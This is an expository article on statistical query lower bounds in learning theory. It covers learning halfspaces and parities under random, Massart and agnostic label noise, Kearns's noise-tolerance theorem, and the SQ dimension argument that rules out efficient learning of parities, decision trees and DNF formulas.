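# Statistical query lower bounds and the computational cost of learning from noisy labels

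## What does it mean to learn well from noisy labels?

Statistical query lower bounds are theorems showing what a large family of learning algorithms cannot do in a reasonable amount of time. They belong to computational learning theory, which studies how much data and computation it takes to learn a rule from examples. The family consists of algorithms that use their data only through approximate averages, a restriction Kearns set out in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries* (1998). Many of the theorems concern data in which some labels are wrong. They show that no efficient algorithm in the family can predict nearly as well as possible from these data, even though the data contain enough information to do so.

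### Learning from examples

An example is a pair (x, y), where the input x is a list of d numbers and the label y is either +1 or −1. In a spam filter, x might record how often each of d words occurs in a message, and y whether a person marked the message as spam. Examples are drawn independently from D, a fixed probability distribution over such pairs that the learning algorithm does not know. The algorithm uses a sample of examples to produce a hypothesis h, a function that predicts a label for every possible input. The misclassification error of h is the probability that h(x) differs from y on a fresh example from D. Error is measured on a fresh example because a lookup table can do well on the sample without predicting new labels well.

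The standard definition of success goes back to Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, and now goes by the name of probably approximately correct, or PAC, learning. In its modern form with clean labels, some unknown target function f from a known class labels every input correctly. The algorithm receives an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ, and must output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis with error at most ε. It must manage this for every f in the class and for every distribution over the inputs. (Valiant's own version was slightly different: a single parameter played the part of both ε and δ, and the hypothesis could miss positive cases but never raise a false alarm.)

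Valiant also required the algorithm to run in polynomial time, which is what "efficient" means in this literature. The number of steps can grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, measured here by d and 1/ε. This is a crude way to separate feasible algorithms from infeasible ones, but the difference can be large. At d = 100, an algorithm that takes d³ steps needs a million of them, and one that takes 2^d steps needs more than 10^30. Valiant already saw that some functions could not be learned under this requirement. If a cipher is secure even against an attacker who can request encodings of chosen messages, then no efficient algorithm can learn the encoding function from examples, although anyone with the key can compute it easily.

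Most of the results on noisy labels concern halfspaces, a very simple class of classifiers. A halfspace computes a weighted sum of the input's coordinates and outputs +1 if the sum reaches a threshold and −1 otherwise: h(x) = sign(w·x − θ). Geometrically, it divides space with a hyperplane and labels each point by which side it is on. An OR of 0/1 features is a halfspace, because it is true exactly when the features sum to at least 1, and an AND is also a halfspace. Halfspaces are easy to learn from clean labels, because each example gives one linear inequality on w and θ, and linear programming finds a solution to all the inequalities in polynomial time.

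A proper learning algorithm must output a member of the class it is learning, so a proper algorithm for halfspaces must output a halfspace. An improper algorithm may output any hypothesis that a computer can evaluate efficiently. This freedom is useful in practice. For example, *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) gives an algorithm that outputs a list of halfspaces, each of which decides the inputs that the earlier ones left undecided. Allowing improper algorithms also makes impossibility results harder to prove, because one must show that every good predictor is hard to find, not just every good halfspace.

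### Three kinds of wrong labels

When labels can be wrong, zero error is usually impossible, so it makes sense to compare a learner with the lowest error that any classifier in the class achieves on the noisy data, called OPT. Learning well from noisy labels means reaching error OPT + ε for any chosen ε > 0. How hard that is depends on how the wrong labels arise.

The mildest assumption is random classification noise, which Angluin and Laird (1988) introduced in *Learning From Noisy Examples*. Here a biased coin flips every label independently with the same probability η, below 1/2. The target function itself then disagrees with a fraction η of the labels, and nothing can do better, so OPT = η. There is an exact relation between a hypothesis's error on noisy labels and its error against the target, which Diochnos (2026) derives in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*,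 a survey chapter:

error on noisy labels = η + (1 − 2η) × error against the target.

A hypothesis disagrees with a noisy label when it is wrong and the label is correct, or when it is right and the label was flipped. If labels are flipped with probability η = 0.1, a hypothesis that is wrong 5% of the time has noisy error 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14. Noise shrinks the differences in error between hypotheses but keeps their order, so the best hypothesis on noisy data is also the best on clean data.

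Under Massart noise, the label of each input x flips with probability η(x), which may vary with x in any way as long as it never exceeds a cap η. This is closer to how people make mistakes, since some cases are harder to label than others. In an equivalent description, which Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos trace to work by Robert Sloan in 1988, an adversary controls each label with probability η and chooses whether to flip it. When η is below 1/2, the correct label is still more likely than the wrong one at every input, so the target is still the best possible classifier. Its error is the average flip rate, OPT = E[η(x)], which is at most η and can be far smaller.

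Agnostic learning makes no assumption about the labels. *Toward efficient agnostic learning* (Kearns, Schapire and Sellie, 1992) explained the name: the algorithm's designer gives up the belief that nature has a simple explanation. OPT is the smallest error that any classifier in the class achieves, whatever the reason for the remaining mistakes. One can picture an adversary who chooses a fraction OPT of the labels and corrupts them. Unlike Massart noise, this allows every label in a region to be wrong. Agnostic learning also covers noiseless data where the true rule is not a halfspace.

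The cap η can be much larger than OPT. Suppose that 95% of examples never have their labels flipped, and the other 5% have them flipped with probability 0.4. This is Massart noise with η = 0.4, because η must bound the flip probability at every input. But OPT = 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02. About 20 of every 1,000 labels are wrong, whereas random classification noise with the same η would flip about 400.

Data with few wrong labels can still be very hard to learn from, because the algorithm does not know which examples are unreliable. If it did, it could set them aside and fit a halfspace to the clean 95% by linear programming. Even if the resulting hypothesis disagreed with the target on every unreliable input, it would disagree with only 60% of the labels there, which would add 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 to its error. Its total error would therefore be at most 0.03 + ε, close to the optimum of 0.02.

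### Why the data are not the obstacle

None of these kinds of noise destroys the information in the data. A learner with unlimited running time can still use that information by picking the hypothesis that disagrees with the fewest labels in the sample.

On n random examples, the observed error of any single hypothesis is usually within about 1/√n of its true error. For a finite class of N hypotheses, Hoeffding's inequality can be used to show that with n = (2/ε²) × ln(2N/δ) examples, all N observed errors are within ε/2 of the true ones at the same time, with probability at least 1 − δ. The hypothesis that best fits the sample then has true error at most OPT + ε, because its observed error is no higher than that of the truly best hypothesis, and each of these two observed errors is off by at most ε/2. This argument doesn't depend on the source of the wrong labels, so it covers agnostic learning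 as well as the milder kinds of noise.

There are infinitely many halfspaces, so we measure the richness of the class by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension instead of ln N. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Halfspaces in the plane can label three points in all eight ways if the points are not all on one line, but they cannot label any set of four points in all sixteen ways, so their VC dimension is 3. In d dimensions it is d + 1. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989) showed in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* that, when running time does not matter, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

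For a class of VC dimension d, on the order of d/ε² examples suffice for error OPT + ε, a bound that *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2020) states for Massart noise. With d = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is a million examples, up to a constant factor. Fewer are needed under Massart noise when the cap η is bounded away from 1/2. The number then grows roughly as d/ε (*Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, 2022), nearly the same as for clean labels.

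### Why the search may be infeasible

Picking the best-fitting hypothesis may be impossible in practice. Hyperplanes in 100 dimensions can split a million points in more than 10^440 different ways, which is far too many to try. Each labeled point gives a linear inequality that the halfspace should satisfy. With clean labels, some halfspace satisfies them all, so linear programming can find one without enumerating the splits. With noisy labels, usually none does, and the task becomes to satisfy as many inequalities as possible, which is much harder.

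Angluin and Laird already found that this kind of search is intractable in general, even for a simpler class, ANDs of unnegated yes/no features. Their proof uses the vertex cover problem, which is to find the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link. This problem is NP-hard, meaning that a polynomial-time method for it would give one for a vast range of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In a network of n points, each point i becomes a positive example whose features are all 1 except for a 0 in place i. Each link between i and j becomes n + 1 identical negative examples with 0s only in places i and j. An AND rejects the negative examples for a link only if it includes feature i or feature j, and otherwise it makes n + 1 mistakes on them. Each feature it includes adds exactly one mistake, on the matching positive example. The AND with the fewest mistakes therefore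 picks out the smallest set of points that touches every link, so a polynomial-time method for finding that AND would also solve vertex cover in polynomial time.

*Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) proves that, even when some AND of features agrees with 99% of the labels, it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that agrees with 51% of them, just above the 50% expected from guessing.

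Learning itself can still be feasible. Diochnos points out that ANDs are efficiently learnable under random classification noise, despite the proof above. An algorithm can skip the best-fit search and use statistics from a large sample to decide, feature by feature, which ones the target cannot contain. The result on halfspaces is also limited, as it applies only to algorithms that output a halfspace. For improper algorithms, which may output other kinds of hypothesis, no NP-hardness result was known when *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) reviewed the matter. The evidence that improper learning is hard rested on other unproved assumptions, such as the security of cryptographic schemes. Statistical query lower bounds apply to improper algorithms and need no unproved assumption, but they restrict how the algorithm may use its data.

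### Two ways to pay for efficiency

An information-computation gap is the difference between the data that suffice in principle and the data or time that efficient algorithms need. Such gaps also occur outside learning. Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, illustrates them with a clique, a group of vertices all connected to one another, hidden in an otherwise random network of n vertices. Exhaustive search can find the clique once it has slightly more than 2 log₂ n members, but the known polynomial-time algorithms need on the order of √n. In a network of a million vertices, that is about 40 members versus roughly 1,000. Wein calls the range between these sizes "possible-but-hard". Whether it is hard for every efficient algorithm or only for the known ones is an open question.

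An efficient algorithm for learning from noisy labels may need extra data to reach the optimal error. Suppose that the labels suffer random classification noise and that the halfspace has a margin γ, which means that no input lies within distance γ of the separating hyperplane. About 1/(γ²ε) examples suffice in principle to come within ε of the optimal error, but the polynomial-time algorithm that Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2023) give in *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Random Classification Noise* uses about 1/(γ²ε²). At ε = 0.01, the efficient algorithm needs roughly a hundred times as much data to reach the same accuracy.

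Learning efficiently also means accepting a worse final error, which more data will not fix. Under Massart noise with arbitrary inputs, for a long time nobody had an efficient algorithm with any useful guarantee. Even with the flip rate capped at 1%, it was unknown how to get the error down to 49% efficiently. In 2019, Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos gave a polynomial-time algorithm that reaches error η + ε. This is optimal when every label flips at rate η, but it can be very poor when most labels are reliable. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2022) stresses that the known efficient algorithms guarantee only about η even when OPT is tiny. *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise* (November 2026) still gives η + ε as the error these algorithms reach, and says that efficient statistical query algorithms cannot close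 the gap to OPT. In the example with 5% unreliable inputs, the guarantee is 0.4 + ε while the optimum is 0.02, and a larger sample reduces only ε.

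## What is a statistical query, and why does it survive random label flips?

Kearns first presented statistical queries at a conference in 1993, as a way to build algorithms that tolerate wrong labels. Angluin and Laird had shown how to learn ANDs from randomly flipped labels, and a few noise-tolerant algorithms for other classes had followed, but nobody had a general method. Kearns showed that an ordinary learning algorithm can be converted automatically into a noise-tolerant one if it relies only on averages over many examples.

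### The oracle

An algorithm in this model does not see examples at all. It sends queries to an oracle, an imaginary go-between that knows the distribution D and returns numbers. A statistical query consists of a function q, which assigns a number between −1 and 1 to every labeled example, and a tolerance τ > 0. The oracle, known as STAT(τ), may return any value v that satisfies

|v − E[q(x, y)]| ≤ τ,

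where E is the average over examples from D. This is the definition in current use, for instance in *Statistical Query Hardness of Multiclass Linear Classification with Random Classification Noise* (2025). Kearns's own queries took only the values 0 and 1, so each one asked for the probability of some event.

In the spam filter, q could be 1 when a message contains the word "invoice" and is spam, and 0 otherwise. If 3% of all messages meet both conditions and the tolerance is 0.01, the oracle may return anything from 0.02 to 0.04. An algorithm can also estimate the error of a hypothesis h with a query that is 1 when h(x) ≠ y and 0 otherwise, since the average of that query is the error. It can estimate a conditional probability, such as the share of spam among messages containing "invoice", by dividing one answer by another. It may also choose each query based on earlier answers.

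The oracle may return any value within the tolerance, and the algorithm must succeed even with the least helpful one. The oracle never returns a value outside the tolerance, so the definition of learning from statistical queries has no failure probability δ. In PAC learning, δ covers the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample, but a statistical query learner doesn't draw a sample.

A class is efficiently learnable from statistical queries if some algorithm reaches error ε for every target in the class and every distribution over the inputs, subject to three limits. The running time, and therefore the number of queries, must be polynomial in the problem's size and in 1/ε. The inverse of the tolerance, 1/τ, must also be polynomial in these quantities, so the tolerance cannot be too small. Each query function q must be computable in polynomial time. Kearns notes that without any constraint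 on time or tolerance, learning from statistical queries would be equivalent to learning from examples.

In many papers, the algorithm can also draw random inputs without their labels. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, 2003) allows this whenever the algorithm does not know the input distribution, because some classes would otherwise be unlearnable for trivial reasons. Label noise does not change these inputs, so drawing them does not affect the results on noise below.

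### Answering queries from a sample

No such oracle exists in practice, but anyone with random examples can stand in for it by averaging q over a sample. The Hoeffding argument used earlier for N hypotheses works for k queries too: with probability at least 1 − δ, all k averages are within τ of their true values when the number of examples is

m = (2/τ²) × ln(2k/δ).

A thousand queries of tolerance 0.01 therefore need about 244,000 examples for a failure probability of 1%, and a million queries need only about 382,000. The sample size depends much more on the tolerance than on the number of queries, since halving τ quadruples the number of examples needed.

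This calculation assumes that the queries do not depend on the sample, but some algorithms choose later queries based on earlier answers. *Statistical Active Learning Algorithms for Noise Tolerance and Differential Privacy* (Balcan and Feldman, 2013) gives a simple example, an algorithm that looks for a threshold θ on a line when the inputs are spread evenly. If θ lies between a and b, and the points above θ are positive, then the positive share of the inputs in that interval is (b − θ)/(b − a). An answer within 1/4 of this share confines θ to an interval half as long, which the next query then examines. If all the answers come from one sample, the later queries may be fitted to chance patterns in that sample, making their averages further from the true values than Hoeffding's inequality suggests.

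The simplest remedy is to draw fresh examples for every query. That multiplies the total by k, so a thousand adaptive queries would take 244 million examples rather than 244,000. Kearns instead draws one sample large enough to give accurate estimates for every query the algorithm could make. Its size grows with the logarithm of the number of possible queries or, if there are infinitely many, with their VC dimension. Either method turns an efficient statistical query algorithm into an efficient PAC algorithm.

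### Rewriting a learner as queries

Learning an AND of yes/no features shows what the conversion involves. The classic algorithm starts with the AND of all d features and deletes every feature that is 0 in some positive example, since a feature in the target must be 1 whenever the label is positive. This works with clean labels, but a single negative example mislabeled as positive can make the algorithm delete several features that belong in the target.

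The lecture notes *Random Classification Noise and Statistical Query models* (Chan, 2021) replace this rule with d queries. For each feature i, let p_i be the probability that the feature is 0 and the label is positive. If the feature is in the target, p_i = 0. Otherwise, keeping it adds at most p_i to the error. The algorithm queries each p_i with tolerance ε/(2d) and keeps the features for which the answer is at most ε/(2d).

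Every feature in the target passes this test, because its true p_i is 0. Any other feature that passes has p_i at most ε/d, the cutoff plus the tolerance. There are at most d of these, so together they add at most ε to the error.

The rewritten algorithm needs more data. With d = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the classic algorithm needs about 9,200 clean examples, enough to reveal every feature with p_i above ε/d at least once. The queries have tolerance 0.0005, and by the formula above, answering them takes about 80 million examples. Both sample sizes are polynomial in d and 1/ε, so both algorithms count as efficient. Most of the difference comes from the crude way STAT measures accuracy, as explained below.

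Kearns also gives a learner for halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin, when the inputs are spread evenly in all directions. Suppose the target is sign(w·x), where w has length 1. For any other direction v, the halfspace sign(v·x) disagrees with the target on a fraction of the inputs equal to the angle between v and w divided by π. A query for the error of sign(v·x) therefore gives the angle. If the answer is 0.25, the angle is about 45 degrees. Querying d linearly independent directions determines all d coordinates of w, and answers accurate to about ε/d suffice for a final error of ε.

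### Dividing out the noise

The queries concern clean labels, but the sample contains labels flipped at rate η. Kearns showed how to recover the clean average from this noisy sample. Balcan and Feldman give the shortest proof, using a decomposition from Bshouty and Feldman (2002), *On Using Extended Statistical Queries to Avoid Membership Queries*.

For a fixed input x, the query q(x, y) can take only two values, q(x, +1) and q(x, −1). Let a(x) be half their sum and b(x) half their difference:

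a(x) = [q(x, +1) + q(x, −1)]/2 and b(x) = [q(x, +1) − q(x, −1)]/2.

Then q(x, y) = a(x) + b(x)y for both y = +1 and y = −1, so the clean average that the algorithm needs is E[a(x)] + E[b(x)y].

The first average does not involve the label, so noise has no effect on it. For the second, let ỹ be the noisy label of an input whose correct label is y. It equals y with probability 1 − η and −y with probability η, so on average it is (1 − η)y − ηy = (1 − 2η)y. Because η is the same for every input, the factor comes out of the average:

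E[b(x)ỹ] = (1 − 2η) × E[b(x)y].

The flips shrink the second average by a known factor, and the learner can undo this by dividing:

E[q(x, y)] = E[a(x)] + E[b(x)ỹ]/(1 − 2η).

Everything on the right can be estimated from noisy data. Suppose a feature in the AND example belongs to the target and is 0 in 30% of inputs. Those inputs are all negative, so p_i = 0. But at η = 0.4, 40% of them are labeled positive, and a learner that simply counted would estimate p_i as 0.12 and discard the feature. Here a(x) and b(x) are both 1/2 when the feature is 0, and both 0 otherwise. The average of a(x) is 0.15 and the noisy average of b(x)ỹ is −0.03. The corrected value is 0.15 − 0.03/0.2 = 0, which matches the true p_i.

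Dividing by 1 − 2η also magnifies the sampling error. To get the whole answer within τ, the learner can estimate each of the two parts within τ/2. For the second part, it must estimate the noisy average within (1 − 2η)τ/2 before dividing. At η = 0.4 the factor 1 − 2η is 0.2, so the estimate must be 5 times finer than without noise, and the sample about 25 times larger. At η = 0.49 the sample must be about 2,500 times larger. Balcan and Feldman note that this quadratic dependence on 1/(1 − 2η) is the best possible.

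The result is Kearns's noise theorem: every class efficiently learnable from statistical queries is also efficiently learnable under random classification noise at any rate η below 1/2, in time polynomial in 1/(1 − 2η) and the usual parameters. Only the procedure that answers the learning algorithm's queries changes. The algorithm's final hypothesis has error at most ε against the target, so by the earlier relation between clean and noisy error, its error on noisy labels is at most η + (1 − 2η)ε, which is within ε of OPT. The theorem also holds for learning under a particular input distribution, so the halfspace learner for evenly spread inputs becomes noise-tolerant too.

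The flip rate may change over time. Kearns lets an adversary fix a separate flip rate for each draw before seeing any examples. The rates can be 0 for a long stretch and 1 during a burst of errors, as long as their average stays below 1/2 by a fixed amount at every sample size. Shuffling the sample spreads the burst evenly over the inputs, so the learner can treat the noise almost as if its rate were constant. Shuffling does not help when the rate depends on the input, as under Massart noise, because the factor 1 − 2η(x) then cannot be taken outside the average.

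### When the flip rate is unknown

The correction uses the noise rate η, which the learner may not know, and a poor guess distorts the answers. If the true rate is 0.4 and the learner assumes 0.39, it divides the noisy correlation by 0.22 instead of 0.2, and a true correlation of 0.5 comes out as about 0.45.

Given an upper bound on η below 1/2, Kearns's learner runs the whole algorithm once for each candidate value of η on a fine grid. At least one candidate is close enough to the true η for every query to get a valid answer, so at least one run produces a good hypothesis. The learner then tests all the hypotheses on a large noisy sample and keeps the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. This works because random flips preserve the order of the hypotheses' errors.

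The grid can be fairly small. If η₀ is the upper bound, about (1/τ) × log(1/(1 − 2η₀)) guesses are enough, a figure Balcan and Feldman credit to Javed Aslam and Scott Decatur. The noisy averages do not depend on the guess, so Kearns uses one sample for all the runs. A technique by Philip Laird removes the need for the upper bound.

### Variants of the oracle

Later work uses several other oracles, partly to describe particular algorithms and partly to make lower bounds stronger or more precise.

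With a correlational statistical query (CSQ), an algorithm can request only E[g(x)y], the correlation between the label and a function g of the input that takes values between −1 and 1. It can get the error of a hypothesis h this way, since the error equals (1 − E[h(x)y])/2. In the decomposition above, b(x)y is a correlational query and a(x) needs no labels. An algorithm that knows the input distribution can compute the average of a(x) without a query, so correlational queries are then as powerful as general ones. They are weaker when the algorithm must work for every distribution without knowing which one it has been given. The survey *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) cites a result by Vitaly Feldman that, in that setting, halfspaces are learnable from general statistical queries but not from correlational ones.

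The honest oracle has no adversary choosing its answers. In Yang's *New Lower Bounds for Statistical Query Learning* (2002), the algorithm supplies q and a sample size m, and the oracle draws m fresh examples and returns the average of q over them. A lower bound against this oracle is stronger because it cannot depend on answers chosen to be unhelpful. *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Cliques* (Feldman, Grigorescu and colleagues, 2012) uses an equivalent oracle that draws one fresh example per query and returns a single bit computed from it. The example must be fresh each time, or an algorithm could read out the same example bit by bit and gain full access to the data.

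The same paper introduced VSTAT(t), whose accuracy closely matches that of an average over t examples. For a query with values between 0 and 1 and true average p, its answer may be off by at most

max(1/t, √(p(1 − p)/t)).

The square root is the standard deviation of an average over t independent yes/no outcomes. It is largest at p = 1/2 and much smaller for rare events. With t = 10,000, VSTAT can be off by up to 0.005 when p = 0.5 but only by up to about 0.0003 when p = 0.001. STAT(0.01), the usual counterpart for a sample of that size, can be off by up to 0.01 in both cases. VSTAT(t) is at least as accurate as STAT(1/√t) and no more accurate than STAT(1/t).

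This explains most of the data that the AND learner seemed to waste. The learner only has to distinguish p_i = 0 from p_i > ε/d, and ε/d is close to zero, where sample averages are most accurate. VSTAT(4d/ε) is enough because it returns at most ε/(4d) for a feature in the target and more than ε/(2d) for a feature that the learner must drop. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is VSTAT(4,000), whereas a tolerance of 0.0005 corresponds to 1/τ² = 4 million examples. Similarly, if a lower bound rules out algorithms that use STAT(τ), a reader who converts τ into 1/τ² examples may overstate how much data the problem requires.

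Whether the oracle's answers are adversarial or random matters less. Feldman and colleagues show that an algorithm with access to VSTAT can simulate t answers from the one-bit oracle if VSTAT's parameter is a constant multiple of t. Lower bounds against VSTAT therefore carry over to algorithms that get one correctly computed bit from each fresh example.

### From building algorithms to proving limits

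Most of Kearns's paper is about what can be learned from statistical queries. It shows that practically every class then known to be efficiently PAC learnable can also be learned efficiently from statistical queries, and therefore from examples with randomly flipped labels. For many of these classes, such as axis-aligned rectangles in high dimension, no efficient noise-tolerant algorithm was previously known.

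The notable exception was the class of parity functions, whose value depends on whether an odd or even number of chosen input bits equal 1. With clean labels they are easy to learn, because each example gives a linear equation modulo 2 and Gaussian elimination solves the system. But Kearns proved that no efficient statistical query algorithm can learn them, and nobody knew an efficient way to learn them from noisy labels either.

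The proof depends only on how little each answer reveals about the target, and researchers soon extended this kind of argument to other classes. By 2012, Feldman and colleagues had applied it to problems outside learning, including a version of the hidden clique problem. They argued that such lower bounds are informative because almost every algorithm that works on random samples already uses only averages or has a natural counterpart that does.

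## How can one prove that statistical queries fail?

A lower bound must cover every algorithm of a given kind, including those nobody has invented yet. This is feasible for statistical query (SQ) algorithms because, if the oracle can give identical answers for many different targets, no SQ algorithm can tell those targets apart, however it processes the answers.

### A game against the oracle

Suppose the algorithm is given the input distribution and d candidate functions, f₁ to f_d, one of which is the target. Each candidate takes values +1 and −1. Because the algorithm has the input distribution, it needs only correlational queries. In each query, it chooses a function h with values between −1 and 1 and requests E[h(x)f(x)], the correlation between h and the target f.

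The proof considers an oracle that returns 0 whenever the tolerance τ allows. An answer of 0 is valid for every candidate whose correlation with h lies between −τ and τ, and it eliminates all the others. The algorithm cannot distinguish the candidates that survive every query, because each would have produced the same zeros. Basing queries on earlier answers does not help, because the algorithm could have predicted those answers. The remaining step is to count the candidates that one zero can eliminate.

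That number depends on how much the candidates resemble one another. The correlation between two candidates, E[f_i(x)f_j(x)], is the probability that they agree minus the probability that they disagree. If the candidates were nearly identical, one function h could correlate strongly with all of them, and the oracle could not return 0. If they are nearly uncorrelated, h can correlate noticeably with only a few.

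In 1994, Blum, Furst and colleagues turned this idea into a measure of difficulty in *Weakly Learning DNF and Characterizing Statistical Query Learning Using Fourier Analysis*. The SQ dimension of a class, under a given input distribution, is the largest d for which the class contains d functions whose pairwise correlations all lie between −1/d and 1/d. (This is Yang's later simplification of the original definition, which required correlations of at most 1/d³.) Blum and colleagues proved that an algorithm whose queries all have tolerance at least 1/d^(1/3) needs at least d^(1/3)/2 queries to do even slightly better than guessing. Their proof took several lemmas, but Szörényi gave a proof of a few lines in *Characterizing Statistical Query Learning*.

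### Why each answer eliminates so few candidates

Let A be the set of candidates whose correlation with h is at least τ, let |A| be their number, and let S be the sum of the functions in A. The correlation between h and S is the sum of |A| correlations, each at least τ, so

E[h(x)S(x)] ≥ |A|τ.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the same quantity from above. It states that the square of E[h(x)S(x)] is at most E[h(x)²] × E[S(x)²]. The first factor is at most 1, because h stays between −1 and 1. Multiplying out the second gives the sum of all correlations between members of A. Each function has correlation 1 with itself, which contributes |A|, and there are fewer than |A|² other terms, each at most 1/d. Therefore

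|A|²τ² ≤ |A| + |A|²/d.

Dividing by |A|² gives τ² ≤ 1/|A| + 1/d, and hence, as long as dτ² is greater than 1,

|A| ≤ d/(dτ² − 1).

The same limit holds for candidates whose correlation with h is −τ or lower. A single zero therefore eliminates at most 2d/(dτ² − 1) of the d candidates, and eliminating them all takes at least

(dτ² − 1)/2

queries. In short, a function that correlates with many candidates at once forces those candidates to correlate with one another, and the definition of SQ dimension rules that out.

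An algorithm gains almost nothing by stopping early and guessing. Its final hypothesis obeys the same inequality as a query, so it can have correlation τ or more with at most d/(dτ² − 1) candidate targets. If more than that remain, the hypothesis has error above (1 − τ)/2 (49.5% when τ = 0.01) on at least one of them. The proof doesn't restrict the form of the hypothesis, so it also covers improper algorithms.

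### Parity functions

Parity functions are the standard example because, on uniformly random bits, any two different ones are exactly uncorrelated. For example, the parity of bits 1 and 2 agrees with the parity of bits 1, 2 and 3 when bit 3 is 0 and disagrees when bit 3 is 1, so they agree half the time. For any other pair, some bit is included in one parity but not the other. Flipping that bit changes only one of the parities, so agreement and disagreement are again equally likely.

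With n bits there are 2^n ways to choose a set of bits, so the SQ dimension is 2^n. For n = 30, that is about 1.07 billion candidates. At tolerance 0.01, each answer eliminates at most about 20,000 of them, and the bound is

(2^30 × 0.0001 − 1)/2 ≈ 53,687 queries.

This is slightly pessimistic. When the candidates are exactly uncorrelated, the squares of their correlations with h add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² = 10,000 of them can have a correlation of 0.01 or more in either direction. Feldman and colleagues give the corresponding bound of τ²(2^n − 1) queries, about 107,000 here, for a problem that includes learning parities.

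A computer can easily make 53,687 queries, but every additional bit doubles the number:

| Input bits | VC dimension | Parity functions | Queries needed at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | about 1 million | 52 |
| 30 | 30 | about 1.07 billion | 53,687 |
| 50 | 50 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 5.6 × 10^10 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 6.3 × 10^25 |

The queries in the last row would take about two billion years at a billion per second. Lowering the bound for 100 bits to a million queries would require a tolerance of about 10^−12, and therefore on the order of 10^24 examples. In general, the number of queries multiplied by 1/τ² must be at least about d/2.

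Yet only 110 clean random examples are almost always enough to identify a parity on 100 bits. A wrong parity matches the label of each example with probability 1/2, so it matches all 110 with probability 2^−110. There are 2^100 parities on 100 bits, so the chance that any wrong one fits all the examples is below 1 in 1,000. The VC dimension of parities on n bits is only n, which reflects how little data are needed. Kearns concluded that the VC dimension of a class cannot give even a rough estimate of how many statistical queries the class requires.

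The two dimensions are still related. Blum and colleagues show that a class of VC dimension d has SQ dimension at least proportional to d under some input distribution, because a class that can label a set of points in every way can also label them according to any parity function. In the other direction, Reyzin cites a theorem by Alexander Sherstov that the SQ dimension is at most 2^(O(d)), or 2 raised to a constant multiple of d. The gap between the two dimensions for parities is therefore about as large as possible.

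### Does the proof depend on an unhelpful oracle?

Kearns's original argument shows that parities are hard mainly because the true answer to a query usually barely changes from one target to another, rather than because the oracle unhelpfully keeps answering zero. He drew the target at random from all parities on n bits and computed how much the true answer to a fixed query varies across targets. For queries with values 0 and 1, the variance is at most 1/2^(n+2). At 100 bits, this is a standard deviation below 10^−15, so the oracle can return the average answer for nearly every target. The hardness is therefore typical of parities, not limited to a few. Randomized algorithms face the same difficulty, because the average answers are likely to be valid for a randomly chosen target whatever queries the algorithm makes.

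Lower bounds also hold against the one-bit oracle, whose answers are not chosen adversarially. Feldman and colleagues prove that an algorithm using this oracle needs on the order of √d examples to learn a class of SQ dimension d. Yang had earlier proved a bound of about d/log d for classes with even smaller correlations, such as parities.

The proof does need a tolerance above zero. With exact answers and uniform inputs, an algorithm could query whether a particular labeled example has nonzero probability, and so learn the label of any input it chose. Blum and colleagues point out that no such lower bound can hold in that case, because their paper also gives an algorithm that does better than guessing on DNF formulas when it can get labels for inputs it chooses.

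### Decision trees and DNF formulas

The bound for parities also applies to any class that contains many of them. A decision tree classifies an input by checking one feature after another, and a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an OR of ANDs. Either can represent a parity of k bits by listing the 2^k possible combinations of bit values. The list is impractically long for large k, but it has only n entries when k = log₂ n.

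With 1,024 features, for example, a tree with 1,024 leaves can compute the parity of any ten of them. There are more than 3 × 10^23 ways to choose ten features, and the resulting parities are all uncorrelated with one another on uniform inputs. At tolerance 0.01, an SQ algorithm therefore needs more than 10^19 queries to learn trees of this size. As n grows, the number of such parities grows faster than any fixed power of n, so Blum and colleagues conclude that SQ algorithms cannot efficiently learn decision trees or DNF formulas of polynomial size, even to an accuracy slightly above guessing.

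They apply the bound to ID3, a standard procedure for growing decision trees from data. ID3 chooses its splits using statistics of the sample, so no modification that keeps it an SQ algorithm will learn all decision trees efficiently. Reyzin (2020) suggests that high SQ dimension helps explain why nobody had found efficient algorithms for these classes even with clean labels.

### How close the bound is to the truth

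The SQ dimension also gives an upper bound on the number of queries needed to find a predictor slightly better than guessing. An algorithm can query the target's correlation with each function in a largest possible set of d nearly uncorrelated functions. At least one of these correlations must be roughly 1/d or more in absolute value, since otherwise the target could be added to the set. So d queries with tolerance about 1/(3d) are enough.

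An algorithm can sometimes do better by testing many candidates at once. In rough outline, Szörényi's method divides a billion uncorrelated candidates into 1,000 blocks of a million and, for each block, queries the sum of its functions divided by 1,000. This combination has a mean square of 1, which is all the elimination proof requires of a query. Its correlation with the target is 0.001 if the target is in the block and 0 otherwise. A tolerance of 0.0004 is enough to distinguish these values, so 1,000 queries find the right block. The lower bound at this tolerance is fairly close, at about 80 queries.

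These results concern weak learning, or predicting slightly better than chance. Some classes are easy to learn weakly but hard to learn well. Szörényi gives the example of functions of the form "bit 1, OR a parity of the other bits". Always predicting "true" is right 75% of the time, and any two functions in the class have correlation 1/2, so the class has no large set of nearly uncorrelated functions. But an algorithm must find the hidden parity to get its error close to zero.

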